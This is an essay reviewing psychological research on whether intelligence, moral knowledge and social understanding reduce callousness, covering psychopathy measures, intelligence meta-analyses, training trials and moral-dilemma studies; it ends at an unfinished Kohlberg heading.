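# Can greater insight improve the values of callous agents?

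## What do "insight", "callous" and "better values" mean?

Callousness is a lasting tendency to give little or no weight to the suffering or interests of others. It does not require ignorance, since some callous people read others well, foresee how they will react and can explain why an act counts as wrong. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed over whether understanding more would make such people kinder, and the same question now arises for artificial agents.

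The view that greater insight improves values is usually traced to Socrates. In *Moral identity in psychopathy*, Glenn, Koleva and colleagues (2010) quote the dictum that to know the good is to do the good, and contrast it with psychopathy. They write that people with psychopathic traits often behave badly even though they know right from wrong, at least in straightforward cases such as whether an act is illegal. They add that ordinary people also fail to do what they judge they should. How strongly either observation counts against Socrates depends on what "know" means and what would count as an improvement in values.

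### Four kinds of insight, four things that might improve

"Insight" covers several abilities, and a person can have some without the others. General intelligence is the ability to reason and solve unfamiliar problems, roughly what IQ tests measure. Moral knowledge is knowing which acts are wrong and why. Understanding other minds is the ability to work out what people think and feel, including how an act will affect them. Self-understanding is knowing one's own motives and one's effect on others. A brilliant engineer may have no idea why colleagues avoid him, and a con artist can know a victim's hopes in detail while deceiving himself about his own motives.

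"Better" is just as ambiguous. Suppose a man in prison for defrauding pensioners completes a course on the harm that fraud does. His moral judgments may change, so that he rates fraud as more serious than he used to. His conduct may change, so that he defrauds nobody after his release. His measured traits may change, so that a psychologist gives him a lower score for callousness. Or his values, meaning what he cares about for its own sake, may change, so that he now minds that the pensioners lost their savings. His judgments, conduct and scores can all change without any change in his values, since he may have learned which answers please a parole board or decided that the money is not worth another sentence.

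Researchers cannot observe values directly, so they have to infer them, in most studies from conduct, such as new convictions, or from answers to tests and questionnaires. Much of the dispute is about when that inference is justified.

### How psychologists define and measure callousness

Much of the evidence comes from research on psychopathy, a personality construct that combines callousness and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial conduct. The modern description originates in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), by the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who compared the condition to colour-blindness. Sackris recounts in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that Cleckley described a highly intelligent patient whom goodness, evil and love could not move, and who could repeat the words without understanding what he was missing.

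The standard measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), by the psychologist Robert Hare. An assessor interviews the person, reads the case records and scores 20 items from 0 (absent) to 2 (a stable trait), for a total out of 40. Larsen, in *Psychopathy Treatment and the Stigma of Yesterday's Research*, puts the conventional cut-off between 25 and 30. An average person scores 5 or 6, according to the University of Toronto's *Outdated understanding of psychopathy impairs treatment, contributes to stigma*. Factor 1 of the checklist covers interpersonal and affective traits: glibness, grandiosity, lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow emotion, lack of empathy and refusal to accept responsibility. Factor 2 covers lifestyle and antisocial traits, such as impulsivity, irresponsibility and juvenile delinquency. Two items, on sexual behaviour and short marriages,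 belong to neither factor.

A patient, law-abiding and thoroughly callous person would be the cleanest test of whether understanding produces care, but would not count as a psychopath on the checklist. Factor 1 has eight items, so a person who shows all of those traits fully and none of the others scores 16, far below the cut-off. Someone with the maximum on the other twelve items already has 24, and needs only one point from Factor 1 to reach 25.

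Cleckley would have counted some such people. He considered the personality traits essential but not crime, as Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) point out in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*. Hare developed the PCL-R among prisoners and gave more weight to crime. The choice of instrument affects how many people are classified as psychopaths. Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults and estimated a prevalence in the general population of 4.5% when they combined all instruments, but 1.2% with the PCL-R alone. The cut-off matters as well. In the group of offenders described in *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, 15.2% were classified as psychopaths at a threshold of 25 and 4.2% at 30. Most researchers now treat psychopathy as a matter of degree, which makes any threshold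 partly arbitrary.

Antisocial personality disorder overlaps with psychopathy but is not the same thing. It is a diagnosis in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, and is based mostly on persistent rule-breaking, deceit, aggression and irresponsibility. The manual has no separate entry for psychopathy and includes psychopathic traits only as a specifier, an optional addition to the antisocial diagnosis. People with antisocial personality disorder range from those with no psychopathic traits to those with full psychopathy, according to *Monitoring the emotional facial reactions of individuals with antisocial personality disorder*, which lists cold-heartedness as one of the main differences.

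Researchers who study children and adolescents use the term "callous-unemotional traits" for low guilt, low empathy, shallow emotion and little concern about doing well at things that matter. Frick and Kemp (2021), in *Conduct Disorders and Empathy Development*, estimate that 25 to 30% of children whose serious conduct problems begin early have these traits. Many of the others lose their tempers easily and are then highly distressed by what they have done to people. A study that counts only fights and thefts would group them with the callous children, even though their concern for others is largely intact.

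The dark triad is another label, and it comes from research on ordinary adults. It covers narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), Machiavellianism (cool, strategic manipulation) and psychopathy. Psychologists usually measure all three by questionnaire, as traits that everyone has to some degree. Someone who scores high in a sample of students may be very different from a prisoner who scores 32 on the PCL-R.

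Empathy also comes in two kinds. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what another person thinks or feels, and affective empathy is being moved by what they feel. Frick and Kemp contrast autistic people, who may struggle to infer what others feel but still react to their distress, with people high in psychopathic traits, who seem to have difficulty with the reaction itself. They also describe a theory that caring normally develops before understanding. A small child who finds a friend's crying unpleasant has a reason to learn to read faces. If that is right, understanding and caring are linked partly because caring leads to understanding, and teaching a callous person to read faces would not necessarily make them care.

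### Reading the numbers

This research often reports a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. If r is 0, people's scores on two measures have no linear relationship, and if r is −1 or 1, a person's score on one can be calculated exactly from their score on the other. Squaring r gives the share of variation the two measures have in common. Glenn and colleagues found r = .44 between the two factors on a self-report psychopathy scale, so each factor accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other, and many people score high on one and low on the other.

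A standardised difference, d, is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups; g is nearly the same but corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Nero, Dressel and colleagues (2025), in *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*, gave a 13-question reasoning test to 288 adults with very high psychopathy scores and 427 others. The averages were 5.16 and 5.57 respectively, with a spread of about 2, so d is roughly 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58 in 100 of the comparison group would score above the high-psychopathy group's average, compared with 50 if the two averages were equal. Neither r nor d shows whether one thing causes another.

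### Is psychopathy one condition?

Larsen, a philosopher of science, warns against confusing a test with the condition it tests for. A blood-sugar reading is evidence of diabetes, but diabetes is a fault in how the body makes or uses insulin, and a person can have an abnormal reading without the disease. Similarly, the PCL-R reliably picks out a type of patient whom clinicians recognise, but that does not mean those patients share an underlying cause. If there is such a cause, some high scorers will not have it. Unlike physicians testing for diabetes, researchers still disagree about what the PCL-R is a test of.

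Brain imaging has not settled the matter. Larsen writes in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* that he and three colleagues counted 791 effects from 38 structural MRI studies of people assessed with Hare's checklist. About 64% were null, meaning that the study found no reliable difference, whereas review articles from the same period reported about 9% nulls on average. The remaining 36% is more than chance alone should produce, but Larsen notes that the findings often point in opposite directions and may reflect drug use, medication or head injuries. Studies of brain activity seem no more consistent. Sackris cites a 2022 meta-analysis of 25 such studies that replicated none of the findings of an earlier meta-analysis, although the two shared 16 publications.

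A person can be callous, in the sense of reliably disregarding others, whether or not a single disorder explains it. But these doubts undermine any argument that infers a fixed nature from a PCL-R score, including the claim that psychopaths cannot be treated. They also mean that an average result for "psychopaths" may cover people who differ in how little they care about others, and why.

### A simple model

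Economists have a compact way to separate what an agent believes from what it cares about. The version below is an illustration, and nobody needs to suppose that people do the sum in their heads. The agent ranks acts by

own gain + w × (estimated effect on others)

where w is the weight the agent gives to other people's welfare. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, used a weight of this sort to explain how people play bargaining games: a positive weight makes a player altruistic, zero makes the player selfish, and a negative weight makes the player spiteful. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, use the same form for everyday choices. Insight corrects the estimates. A change of values changes w.

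Suppose a factory owner can save 10 units by pouring solvent into a stream. She believes this will do 5 units of harm to her neighbours. Then she learns from a report that the true harm is 100. She pours whenever the total score for pouring is above 0, which is the score for leaving the stream alone.

| Weight on others (w) | Score while she expects harm of 5 | Score once she knows the harm is 100 |
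|---|---|---|
| 0 (indifferent) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 (cares a little) | 9 | −10 |
| −0.2 (sadistic) | 11 | 30 |

With w at 0 the report makes no difference, because any number multiplied by zero is zero. With w at 0.2 the report stops her, but a positive weight can be too small to do so. At 0.05 the score falls only to 5, and she pours anyway. With a negative w the report makes the act more attractive.

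A fine of 20 would stop the indifferent owner whether or not she had read the report, since it lowers her score to −10. Her conduct would improve without any change in her values. The fine would also have stopped the sadistic owner while she expected little harm (11 − 20 = −9), but it no longer deters her once she knows the truth (30 − 20 = 10). Insight can also raise the first term of the sum, the agent's own gain. A swindler who learns which customers are lonely can better estimate what he would gain from cheating them, and so finds more victims.

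Self-understanding fits the model less neatly. An agent might discover that its own w is close to zero, and it may or may not mind. According to Larsen, Cleckley thought it a bad sign for treatment that his psychopathic patients, unlike his others, did not appear to see their own attitudes as a problem. The formula does not settle the dispute over whether reasoning itself could raise w.

Estimates and weights are also harder to separate than the formula suggests. Levine could not explain the bargaining results with a fixed weight for each player. He got a better fit by letting the weight depend partly on how altruistic the player believed the opponent to be. In that version, even a player whose own coefficient is zero gives some weight to an opponent who seems kind, so learning about an opponent can raise the weight a player gives them, or lower it if the opponent turns out to be spiteful.

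It is hard to infer w from behaviour because many weights can explain the same act. In an example from Qi and colleagues, someone who refuses to give a stranger a coat on a cold night may value their own warmth slightly more than the stranger's, or may want the stranger to freeze. A choice between $5 for oneself and $10 for another person shows only whether w is above or below 0.5. A researcher would need 49 such choices to measure w to within 0.1 across the range from −2 to 3, so Qi and colleagues designed a slider that gets an estimate from one response.

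Answers to moral questions can be even more misleading. In a sacrificial dilemma, people say whether it is right to harm one person to save several. They may say yes because they want to save more lives or because they care little about the person harmed. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* found that people who said yes more often also scored somewhat higher on the callous, manipulative side of psychopathy (r = .22), and that this trait was associated with weaker identification with humanity as a whole (r = −.40).

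Nero and colleagues came closer to measuring the weight itself. They asked each participant to name seven real people, from the closest person in their life to a near stranger, and to choose repeatedly between keeping a sum of money and splitting $150 equally with one of them. Someone who turns down $155 to split the $150 gives up $80 so that the other person gets $75, which means they value that person's money slightly more than their own. The higher people scored on psychopathy, the faster their generosity declined with social distance, and this lower valuation of others statistically accounted for part of the high-psychopathy group's greater antisocial behaviour. The researchers measured each person only once, so they could not test whether the weight rises when someone comes to understand more.

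## Are more intelligent people less callous?

General intelligence is the easiest kind of insight to start with because it is one of the most studied traits in psychology. Film villains are often brilliant, and Hannibal Lecter is the usual example. In clinical writing, Cleckley listed "good intelligence" among the psychopath's characteristics, although Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, argues that Cleckley was mostly describing a show of intellect rather than real ability.

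### Evil geniuses or people making do?

The "evil genius" hypothesis in psychology holds that exploitative people are more intelligent than average. Paulhus and Williams, who coined the term "dark triad" in 2002, suggested that high intelligence may make treating people badly less risky, for instance because a clever liar is harder to catch. The rival "compensatory" hypothesis holds that people who lack the ability to get ahead through school or skilled work manipulate others instead.

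The evil genius hypothesis predicts a positive correlation between intelligence and dark traits, and the compensatory hypothesis predicts a negative one. Both are about when dark traits benefit the people who have them, and neither implies that intelligence makes anyone care more about other people. The Socratic view that understanding improves values also predicts a negative correlation. A negative correlation therefore would not distinguish the Socratic view from the compensatory hypothesis, and a correlation near zero would be some evidence against all three.

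*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested the two hypotheses by pooling 48 independent samples with 10,313 people. The average correlations of intelligence with narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy all fell between −.05 and .03, and none differed reliably from zero. In 35 cases the correlation was between −.10 and .10.

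Michels later averaged the results of 143 studies. The average correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was −.075 (95% confidence interval −.100 to −.050). The correlations for Machiavellianism (.024) and narcissism (.025) had confidence intervals that included zero. The psychopathy estimate is based on 34,253 people, while the other two are based on fewer than 3,000 each.

With that many people, even a tiny correlation is statistically significant, so its size matters more. Squaring −.075 gives about .006, so intelligence and psychopathy share roughly 0.6% of their variation. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 48 in 100 people of above-average intelligence have above-average psychopathy scores, compared with 52 in 100 people of below-average intelligence. Such a weak relationship is roughly what one would expect among humans if the orthogonality thesis is right that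 almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

### The callous part of psychopathy

A total psychopathy score mixes callousness with impulsiveness and crime, so it could hide a stronger relation between intelligence and callousness. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) broke the score into its parts in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*. They pooled 94 studies with 46,784 people, including the prisoners, patients and children whom O'Boyle and colleagues had left out. They looked at the two factors and at four smaller groups of traits, called facets. Factor 1 divides into an interpersonal facet, which includes charm and manipulation, and an affective facet, which includes lack of remorse and empathy. Factor 2 divides into a lifestyle facet and an antisocial facet.

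| Measure | Correlation with general intelligence | Shared variation | Reliably different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, total | −.07 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Factor 1 | .01 | under 0.1% | No |
| Interpersonal facet | .14 | 2.0% | Yes, narrowly |
| Affective facet | −.16 | 2.6% | Yes |
| Factor 2 | −.09 | 0.8% | Yes |
| Lifestyle facet | −.05 | 0.3% | No |
| Antisocial facet | −.12 | 1.4% | No |
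| Antisocial personality disorder | −.13 | 1.7% | Yes |

Of these facets, the affective one is closest to callousness, and it correlates negatively with intelligence. By this estimate, about 45 in 100 people of above-average intelligence score above average for remorselessness and lack of empathy, compared with 55 in 100 people of below-average intelligence. So more intelligent people seem to be a little less callous on average, but many are still callous.

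Factor 1 as a whole shows no relation to intelligence, perhaps because its two facets correlate with intelligence in opposite directions. The positive correlation for the interpersonal facet is the best evidence there is for the idea of the evil genius, but it is weak evidence. The correlation only just reached statistical significance (p = .044), and it disappeared when the researchers looked at verbal and non-verbal ability separately. Michels found no relation between intelligence and this facet. Smooth talkers do not appear to have unusual verbal ability either, since verbal ability had a slightly stronger negative correlation with total psychopathy (−.12) than non-verbal ability did (−.05).

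Some questionnaires also count boldness, meaning social confidence and calm under stress, as a psychopathic trait. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that boldness correlated positively with intelligence (.15). Bold people need not be callous, so counting boldness can make psychopaths as a group look more intelligent without showing anything about how much they care about others.

Antisocial personality disorder is defined mostly by conduct, and its correlation with intelligence was −.13. Conduct disorder, which covers persistent aggression, theft and serious rule-breaking in the young, had a similar correlation of −.11 in the manuscript and −.13 in the published article. The correlations for both disorders look stronger than the −.07 for psychopathy, but the differences among the three conditions could easily be due to chance. Criminals tend to have lower IQ scores than other people,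 which probably explains much of the negative relation for these two diagnoses and for Factor 2. A boy who does badly at school, starts stealing and is convicted several times will score higher on Factor 2 even if he feels terrible about his victims.

Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues (2020) report in *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* that the facet estimates rest on only 6 to 12 correlations each. Their own study is a useful check because it followed the same people for forty years. It used data on boys from a white working-class area of London who took vocabulary and pattern-completion tests at age 8. Of these, 292 were assessed at age 48 with a 12-item version of Hare's checklist. Those with lower childhood scores had somewhat higher scores on the affective and antisocial facets, with standardised coefficients between −.17 and −.27 after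 adjustment for the father's occupation. The interpersonal facet again had no reliable relation with intelligence.

### Emotional intelligence

Skill with emotions may be more useful to a manipulator than skill with number puzzles. Emotional intelligence is the ability to recognise, use and manage emotions, one's own and other people's. Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits*, pooled 38 studies and estimated that emotional intelligence correlates −.29 with Machiavellianism, −.17 with psychopathy and .02 with narcissism. These figures (ρ) estimate what the correlations would be if the tests had no measurement error. The correction makes them larger, so they are not directly comparable with the raw correlations for IQ. The −.29 correlation represents about 8% of shared variation, and its direction is the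 opposite of what the evil genius hypothesis predicts, since more Machiavellian people have, on average, lower emotional intelligence.

This correlation seems to support Socrates more than the IQ results do, but part of it may come from how psychologists define emotional intelligence. In an influential 1990 article, Salovey and Mayer treated empathy as a central part of emotional intelligence, and defined empathy as both comprehending another person's feelings and re-experiencing them. Re-experiencing them is affective empathy. If a test counts affective empathy toward the score, callous people will score low because they are callous, even if they understand other people's feelings well.

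Many studies also measure emotional intelligence by asking people to describe themselves. These questionnaires overlap heavily with general personality tests, so a high score may mostly indicate a friendly and dependable person. But self-description cannot be the whole explanation, because tests with right and wrong answers gave slightly stronger correlations, −.31 for Machiavellianism and −.21 for psychopathy. It is still unclear whether low emotional intelligence leads to callousness or the reverse. In the theory Frick and Kemp describe, an indifferent child has less reason to learn to read other people's distress, and so would grow up with the same low score.

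How people use emotional skill may also depend on their values. Nagler, Reiter and colleagues (2014) studied 594 people in *Is there a "dark intelligence"?* and found that the relation between emotional intelligence and manipulating others' emotions varied with narcissism and psychopathy. This fits the simple model in the previous section, in which a better estimate of how others will react can serve an agent who wants to help them or one who wants to use them.

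### Why studies disagree

Some individual studies have found a much stronger relation than the averages suggest. In *Evil geniuses?* (2018), Dolan reports on research by Kowalski and colleagues with 128 Polish high-school students. Those with more Machiavellian attitudes tended to score higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. Kowalski suggested that earlier studies had missed this because they relied on tests of crystallised intelligence, which depends more on learning and culture. Michels' results give that explanation little support, since Machiavellianism had no meaningful relation with non-verbal ability either, and non-verbal tests mostly measure reasoning. The sample may matter more, since Kowalski's students had above-average IQs, and O'Boyle and colleagues had already found a slight positive relation between intelligence and Machiavellianism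 among students (.08) and a slight negative one among other adults (−.04).

Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?*, found a different pattern among 701 people tested for the website Clearer Thinking. More intelligent people scored lower on narcissism (r = −.20) and on sadism (r = −.24), which the researchers measured in place of psychopathy. Machiavellianism had no relation with IQ (r = −.02). The sadism result is interesting because a sadist wants other people to be worse off, which is further from ordinary concern than indifference is. But it is weaker evidence because the study's narcissism figure is so far from the zero that both large meta-analyses found. Erceg and colleagues say they do not know why their results differ.

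The average correlation between intelligence and psychopathy, −.07, is a poor guide to any particular group because the results vary widely between studies. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues estimate that 83% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance (I² = 83%). The correlation was −.19 in samples of women and −.03 in samples of men, but the researchers had not expected this gap and caution against relying on it until others have replicated it. Age, country, type of IQ test and most other features of the studies explained little of the variation.

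Prisoners are not a fair sample of callous people, because of how people end up in prison. Suppose that callousness and low intelligence each make a prison sentence more likely. Intelligent prisoners are then more likely to be callous than other intelligent people, because low intelligence can't explain why they are in prison. This makes the correlation between intelligence and callousness look less negative inside prison than outside. Studies of prisoners also miss callous people who are clever enough to avoid conviction. Comparing prisoners with other people is difficult too, because most research with Hare's checklist takes place in prisons and secure hospitals, while most research outside them uses questionnaires. A difference between the two could come from the people or from the test. However, in the data that Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues pooled, the source of the sample made no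 reliable difference to the correlation between intelligence and total psychopathy.

Michels also obtained the original data from seven studies that used versions of Hare's checklist, covering 966 people. Within most of the studies, the correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was around −.1. When Michels merged the data, it strengthened to −.32, meaning the two measures shared about 10% of their variation. One explanation is that each study included too narrow a range of people, which tends to shrink a correlation. Another is that merging created most of the effect. If one institution houses people with high psychopathy and low IQ scores, and another houses people with the reverse, the combined data will show a negative correlation even if there is none within either institution. Michels puts more trust in the average of more than a hundred studies, which seems right. O'Boyle and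 colleagues had wondered whether moderately dark people might be the most intelligent, with lower intelligence at both extremes, but a curve fitted the merged data hardly better than a straight line.

Self-report is a particular problem for the dark triad because the questionnaires rely on manipulative people to describe themselves honestly. If more intelligent people are better at spotting the answer that makes them look good, they will appear less callous than they are. Kowalski raises the concern that psychopathic people may not try very hard on IQ tests. Either error would produce a negative correlation between intelligence and callousness where there was none, or exaggerate a small one. Random error in the tests would instead make a real correlation look weaker. O'Boyle and colleagues recommend asking people who know the participants to rate them, which would address the self-report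 problem but not low effort on the IQ tests.

### Would raising intelligence change anything?

Even if the small negative relation with callousness is real, it comes from comparing different people, so it does not show what would happen if one callous person became more intelligent. In the London study, the boys took their tests at 8, so an adult life of drinking and fighting cannot have lowered their scores. But something earlier, such as neglect at home, could have affected both their intelligence and their later concern for others. The analysis also had no measure of callousness at 8, so it cannot show whether the brighter boys became kinder or were already kinder at that age.

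An experiment would be better evidence, and studies of cognitive training are the closest available. Participants practise tasks meant to strengthen abilities such as attention, memory or flexible thinking. Antisocial people tend to do worse on tests of planning and self-control, so they might behave better if those abilities improved. *Reducing antisocial behavior through cognitive training* (Pezzoli, Therond and colleagues, 2024) covers 14 studies of such training with 601 participants, who were mostly men and had an average age of 39.

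People who received training showed less antisocial behaviour afterwards than control groups did (g = 0.36, p = .003). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person showed less of it than about 64% of the controls. The effect is worthwhile, but it does not by itself show that better thinking caused the improvement.

The other half of the results makes that conclusion hard to defend. If training works by raising ability, trained people should do better on cognitive tests, but in the controlled trials Pezzoli and colleagues found no reliable gain (g = 0.11, p = .27). If training had no effect on cognition, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Studies that tested people before and after training, with no control group, reported a much bigger gain (g = 0.51). But people usually do better the second time they take a test, and these studies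 can't show how much of the improvement would have happened without training.

These findings do not prove that the training left ability unchanged. The true gain may be small, or the researchers may have tested abilities that the exercises did not train. Pezzoli and colleagues ask future studies to match the tests more closely to the exercises. But conduct could have improved for reasons other than a gain in ability. Participants may have benefited from regular contact with staff, got into the habit of pausing before they acted, or wanted to show the trainers that the programme had worked.

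One way to separate these explanations is to check whether the people whose thinking improved most also improved most in their conduct. A pilot trial did this with men who had been violent towards their partners. All of them attended the usual intervention programme, and some also received cognitive training while the others received a placebo version. *Cognitive Flexibility and Reaction Time Improvements After Cognitive Training* reports that the trained men became faster and more flexible on some tests, though not better at working memory, attention or recognising emotions, and that they ended with a lower assessed risk of reoffending. The trial found no link between the two changes, and so no evidence that sharper thinking lowered the risk, but it was small and used a very strict threshold for statistical significance (.001), so it could have missed a moderate link.

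Training in social understanding looks more promising than training in memory or attention, and Pezzoli and colleagues found that it had larger effects. In *Improving Negative Emotion Recognition in Young Offenders Reduces Subsequent Crime*, Hubble, Bowen and colleagues (2015) taught 24 young offenders to recognise facial expressions and compared them with 26 others of similar age, background, IQ and criminal record. The trained group became better at recognising fear, sadness and anger. Both groups committed fewer crimes over the next six months, but the severity of the crimes fell significantly only in the trained group. The training may not have caused this difference, because a significant change in one small group and a non-significant change in another can differ by chance.

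Even if the effect is real, it could have occurred without any change of values. A boy who minds frightening people but often fails to notice their fear will behave better once he learns to notice it. Learning this would do nothing for a boy who doesn't mind frightening people. Hubble and colleagues did not select offenders for callousness, so their sample probably included both kinds of boy.

A more direct test would be to recruit people who score high on the affective facet and have them divide real money with others before and after training, much as Nero and colleagues did without the training. If their reasoning improved but they still kept the money, greater ability would not have changed their values.

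## Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Someone can reason well and still know little about morality. Teaching callous people which acts are wrong, and why, might therefore improve their values, though this kind of teaching would add nothing if they already know. Whether psychopaths know right from wrong also matters in court. The philosopher Neil Levy argued in 2008 that psychopaths are not morally responsible because they lack the relevant moral knowledge. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, doubt that the evidence is strong enough to excuse them on those grounds.

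Psychologists have tested psychopaths' moral knowledge in several ways. The results conflict, partly because the tests measure different things and partly because some tests have no agreed right answers.

### Moral rules and conventions

Hitting a classmate is a moral violation because it hurts someone, while wearing pyjamas to class only breaks a social convention. Most children can tell the difference by the age of three or four. They say that if the teacher gave permission, wearing pyjamas would be fine but hitting would still be wrong. Asking whether permission would make an act acceptable is a better test than asking whether the act is allowed, because a child who had only memorised a list of forbidden acts would not know which of them a teacher could permit.

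The psychologist James Blair reported in 1995 that psychopaths failed this test. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, his participants were psychiatric hospital patients legally classified as having "psychopathic disorder". They tended to judge both kinds of violation equally forbidden, and when they explained why an act was wrong, they were more likely to cite the rules than the victim's suffering. Blair's explanation was that people who do not respond emotionally to distress never learn to treat harmful acts as a special category.

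However, the patients treated wearing pyjamas like hitting, as wrong even with permission, whereas someone with no grasp of morality might be expected to treat both as acceptable once permitted. Patients who hope to be released have an incentive to condemn everything, which may explain the mistake. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) also object that the scenarios were written for children, so it is unclear how adult psychopaths would do on adult versions. They add that young people with psychopathic traits make the opposite mistake, judging most violations permissible, which is hard to explain if the same emotional deficit is responsible at both ages.

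Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a version of the moral/conventional test that made strategic answers harder. The prisoners had to label each act either a moral or a conventional wrong, so anyone who called every act a moral wrong would mislabel all the conventional ones. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well prisoners did. Some narrower groups of psychopathic traits did, and so did IQ. The IQ result suggests that some people fail the test because they find it difficult rather than because they are callous. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, take the study's results as a sign that Blair's classic finding may need revision.

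A prisoner could pass the forced-choice test by knowing how most people would sort the acts. Passing would show that he knows his society's morality, but he might still think the rule against hitting is as arbitrary as the rule against pyjamas.

### Sacrificial dilemmas

In the best-known sacrificial dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can use a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Psychologists call the second version "personal" because it involves direct physical harm, and the first "impersonal". Most people find pulling the switch more acceptable than pushing the man, although the death toll is the same. If an emotional aversion to hurting someone explains the difference, psychopaths should be more willing than other people to push the man.

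Cima and colleagues gave 21 such dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, and to 35 healthy men. All three groups endorsed the impersonal sacrifices more often than the personal ones, and the groups did not differ reliably on either kind. During a standard stress test, stress hormone levels had risen significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths. The researchers concluded that people can make these judgments without normal emotional responses, and that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care.

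The experiment did not measure how much the men cared about anyone, so it does not support the second half of that conclusion. The first half relies on finding no difference between groups in a very small sample. With 14 people in one group and 35 in the other, the averages must differ by more than 0.6 standard deviations to reach statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a medium-sized difference. The psychopaths endorsed the sacrifice more often than the comparison groups on 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas in which it would benefit other people, but the answers varied too much for this difference to be reliable.

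The wording of the question also matters. Cima and colleagues asked "Would you", which is a question about conduct. Tassy and colleagues asked separately what participants would do and what is acceptable, and reported the result in their paper's title, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. If this finding holds, what people say they would do is a poor guide to what they think is right. The result fits the idea that psychopathic people know the norms but give them less weight, although the participants were students rather than offenders.

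Larger samples do show a small difference. Marshall and colleagues pooled 23 studies of psychopathy and moral judgment, with 4,376 participants. People with higher psychopathy scores were slightly more willing to sacrifice one person to save several (r = .16), so the two measures share less than 3% of their variation. The correlation was no larger for personal dilemmas (.06) than for impersonal ones (.09), which doesn't fit well with the theory that psychopaths differ because they feel less aversion to direct physical harm. Different psychopathic traits may also affect moral judgment in different directions, as *Rational, emotional, or both?* found, in which case a total score would hide some of the effect.

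Even a large correlation would not have shown that psychopaths don't know right from wrong. Many philosophers think it is right to push the man, and nobody doubts that they know killing is usually wrong. As discussed in the first section, people can also favour the sacrifice because they care little about the person who dies.

### Separating consequences from norms

Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, describe a way to tell a wish to save more lives from indifference to the norm against killing. They also allow for a third influence. The sacrifice usually involves doing something, so people who simply prefer to act will choose it too. The CNI model, named after its three parameters, uses four versions of each dilemma to separate these influences. It treats the probability that someone will act as

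C × b + (1 − C) × N × r + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

C is sensitivity to consequences, N is sensitivity to moral norms and I is a general preference for doing nothing. All three range from 0 to 1. b is 1 if acting would do more good than harm and 0 otherwise, while r is 1 if a norm requires the act and 0 if a norm forbids it. Consequences determine some of a person's answers, norms determine some of the rest, and the remainder depend on the person's general tendency to act or not.

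In one of the dilemmas, you run a hospital where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, you can stop the virus spreading by giving her a medicine that will kill her. In the other two, you can save her life by sending her home for treatment, at the risk of spreading the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and only causes stomach cramps in the other.

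The table gives the probability of acting for two imaginary people. Anna is sensitive to both consequences and norms (C = 0.5, N = 0.6). Ben is only slightly sensitive to consequences and ignores norms (C = 0.2, N = 0). Neither has a general preference for action or inaction (I = 0.5).

| Decision | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Give the fatal medicine to stop a deadly virus | 60% | 60% |
| Give the fatal medicine to prevent stomach cramps | 10% | 40% |
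| Send her home, risking an outbreak of stomach cramps | 90% | 60% |
| Send her home, risking an outbreak of a deadly virus | 40% | 40% |

The first row has the same structure as a trolley problem. A researcher who used only that version would think Anna and Ben had the same morality, because only the other versions show that Ben will often kill someone to spare other people stomach cramps.

In *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, Luke, Neumann and Gawronski applied the model to 443 people. More psychopathic people were less sensitive to moral norms, but psychopathy was not reliably related to sensitivity to consequences or to the preference for inaction. The interpersonal and affective traits were each independently linked to weaker norm sensitivity, so impulsiveness and antisocial conduct cannot account for it. This is better evidence of a real difference than most trolley studies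 provide, because the researchers registered their plan in advance and the model separates motives that a trolley problem mixes together.

The study also bears on a wider dispute. Larsen's analysis of decades of research found little scientific support for common beliefs about psychopathy, according to the University of Toronto Mississauga's *Revisiting ‘The Psychopath Test’*. Luke and colleagues have criticised a review by Larsen and colleagues. Luke and colleagues' results make it harder to maintain that psychopathic people respond to moral problems just as others do. But low sensitivity to norms is a pattern of choices, and it doesn't show whether a person knows the norms. Someone would score low on N whether they had never heard that killing patients is wrong or knew it and gave it no weight.

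### Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning

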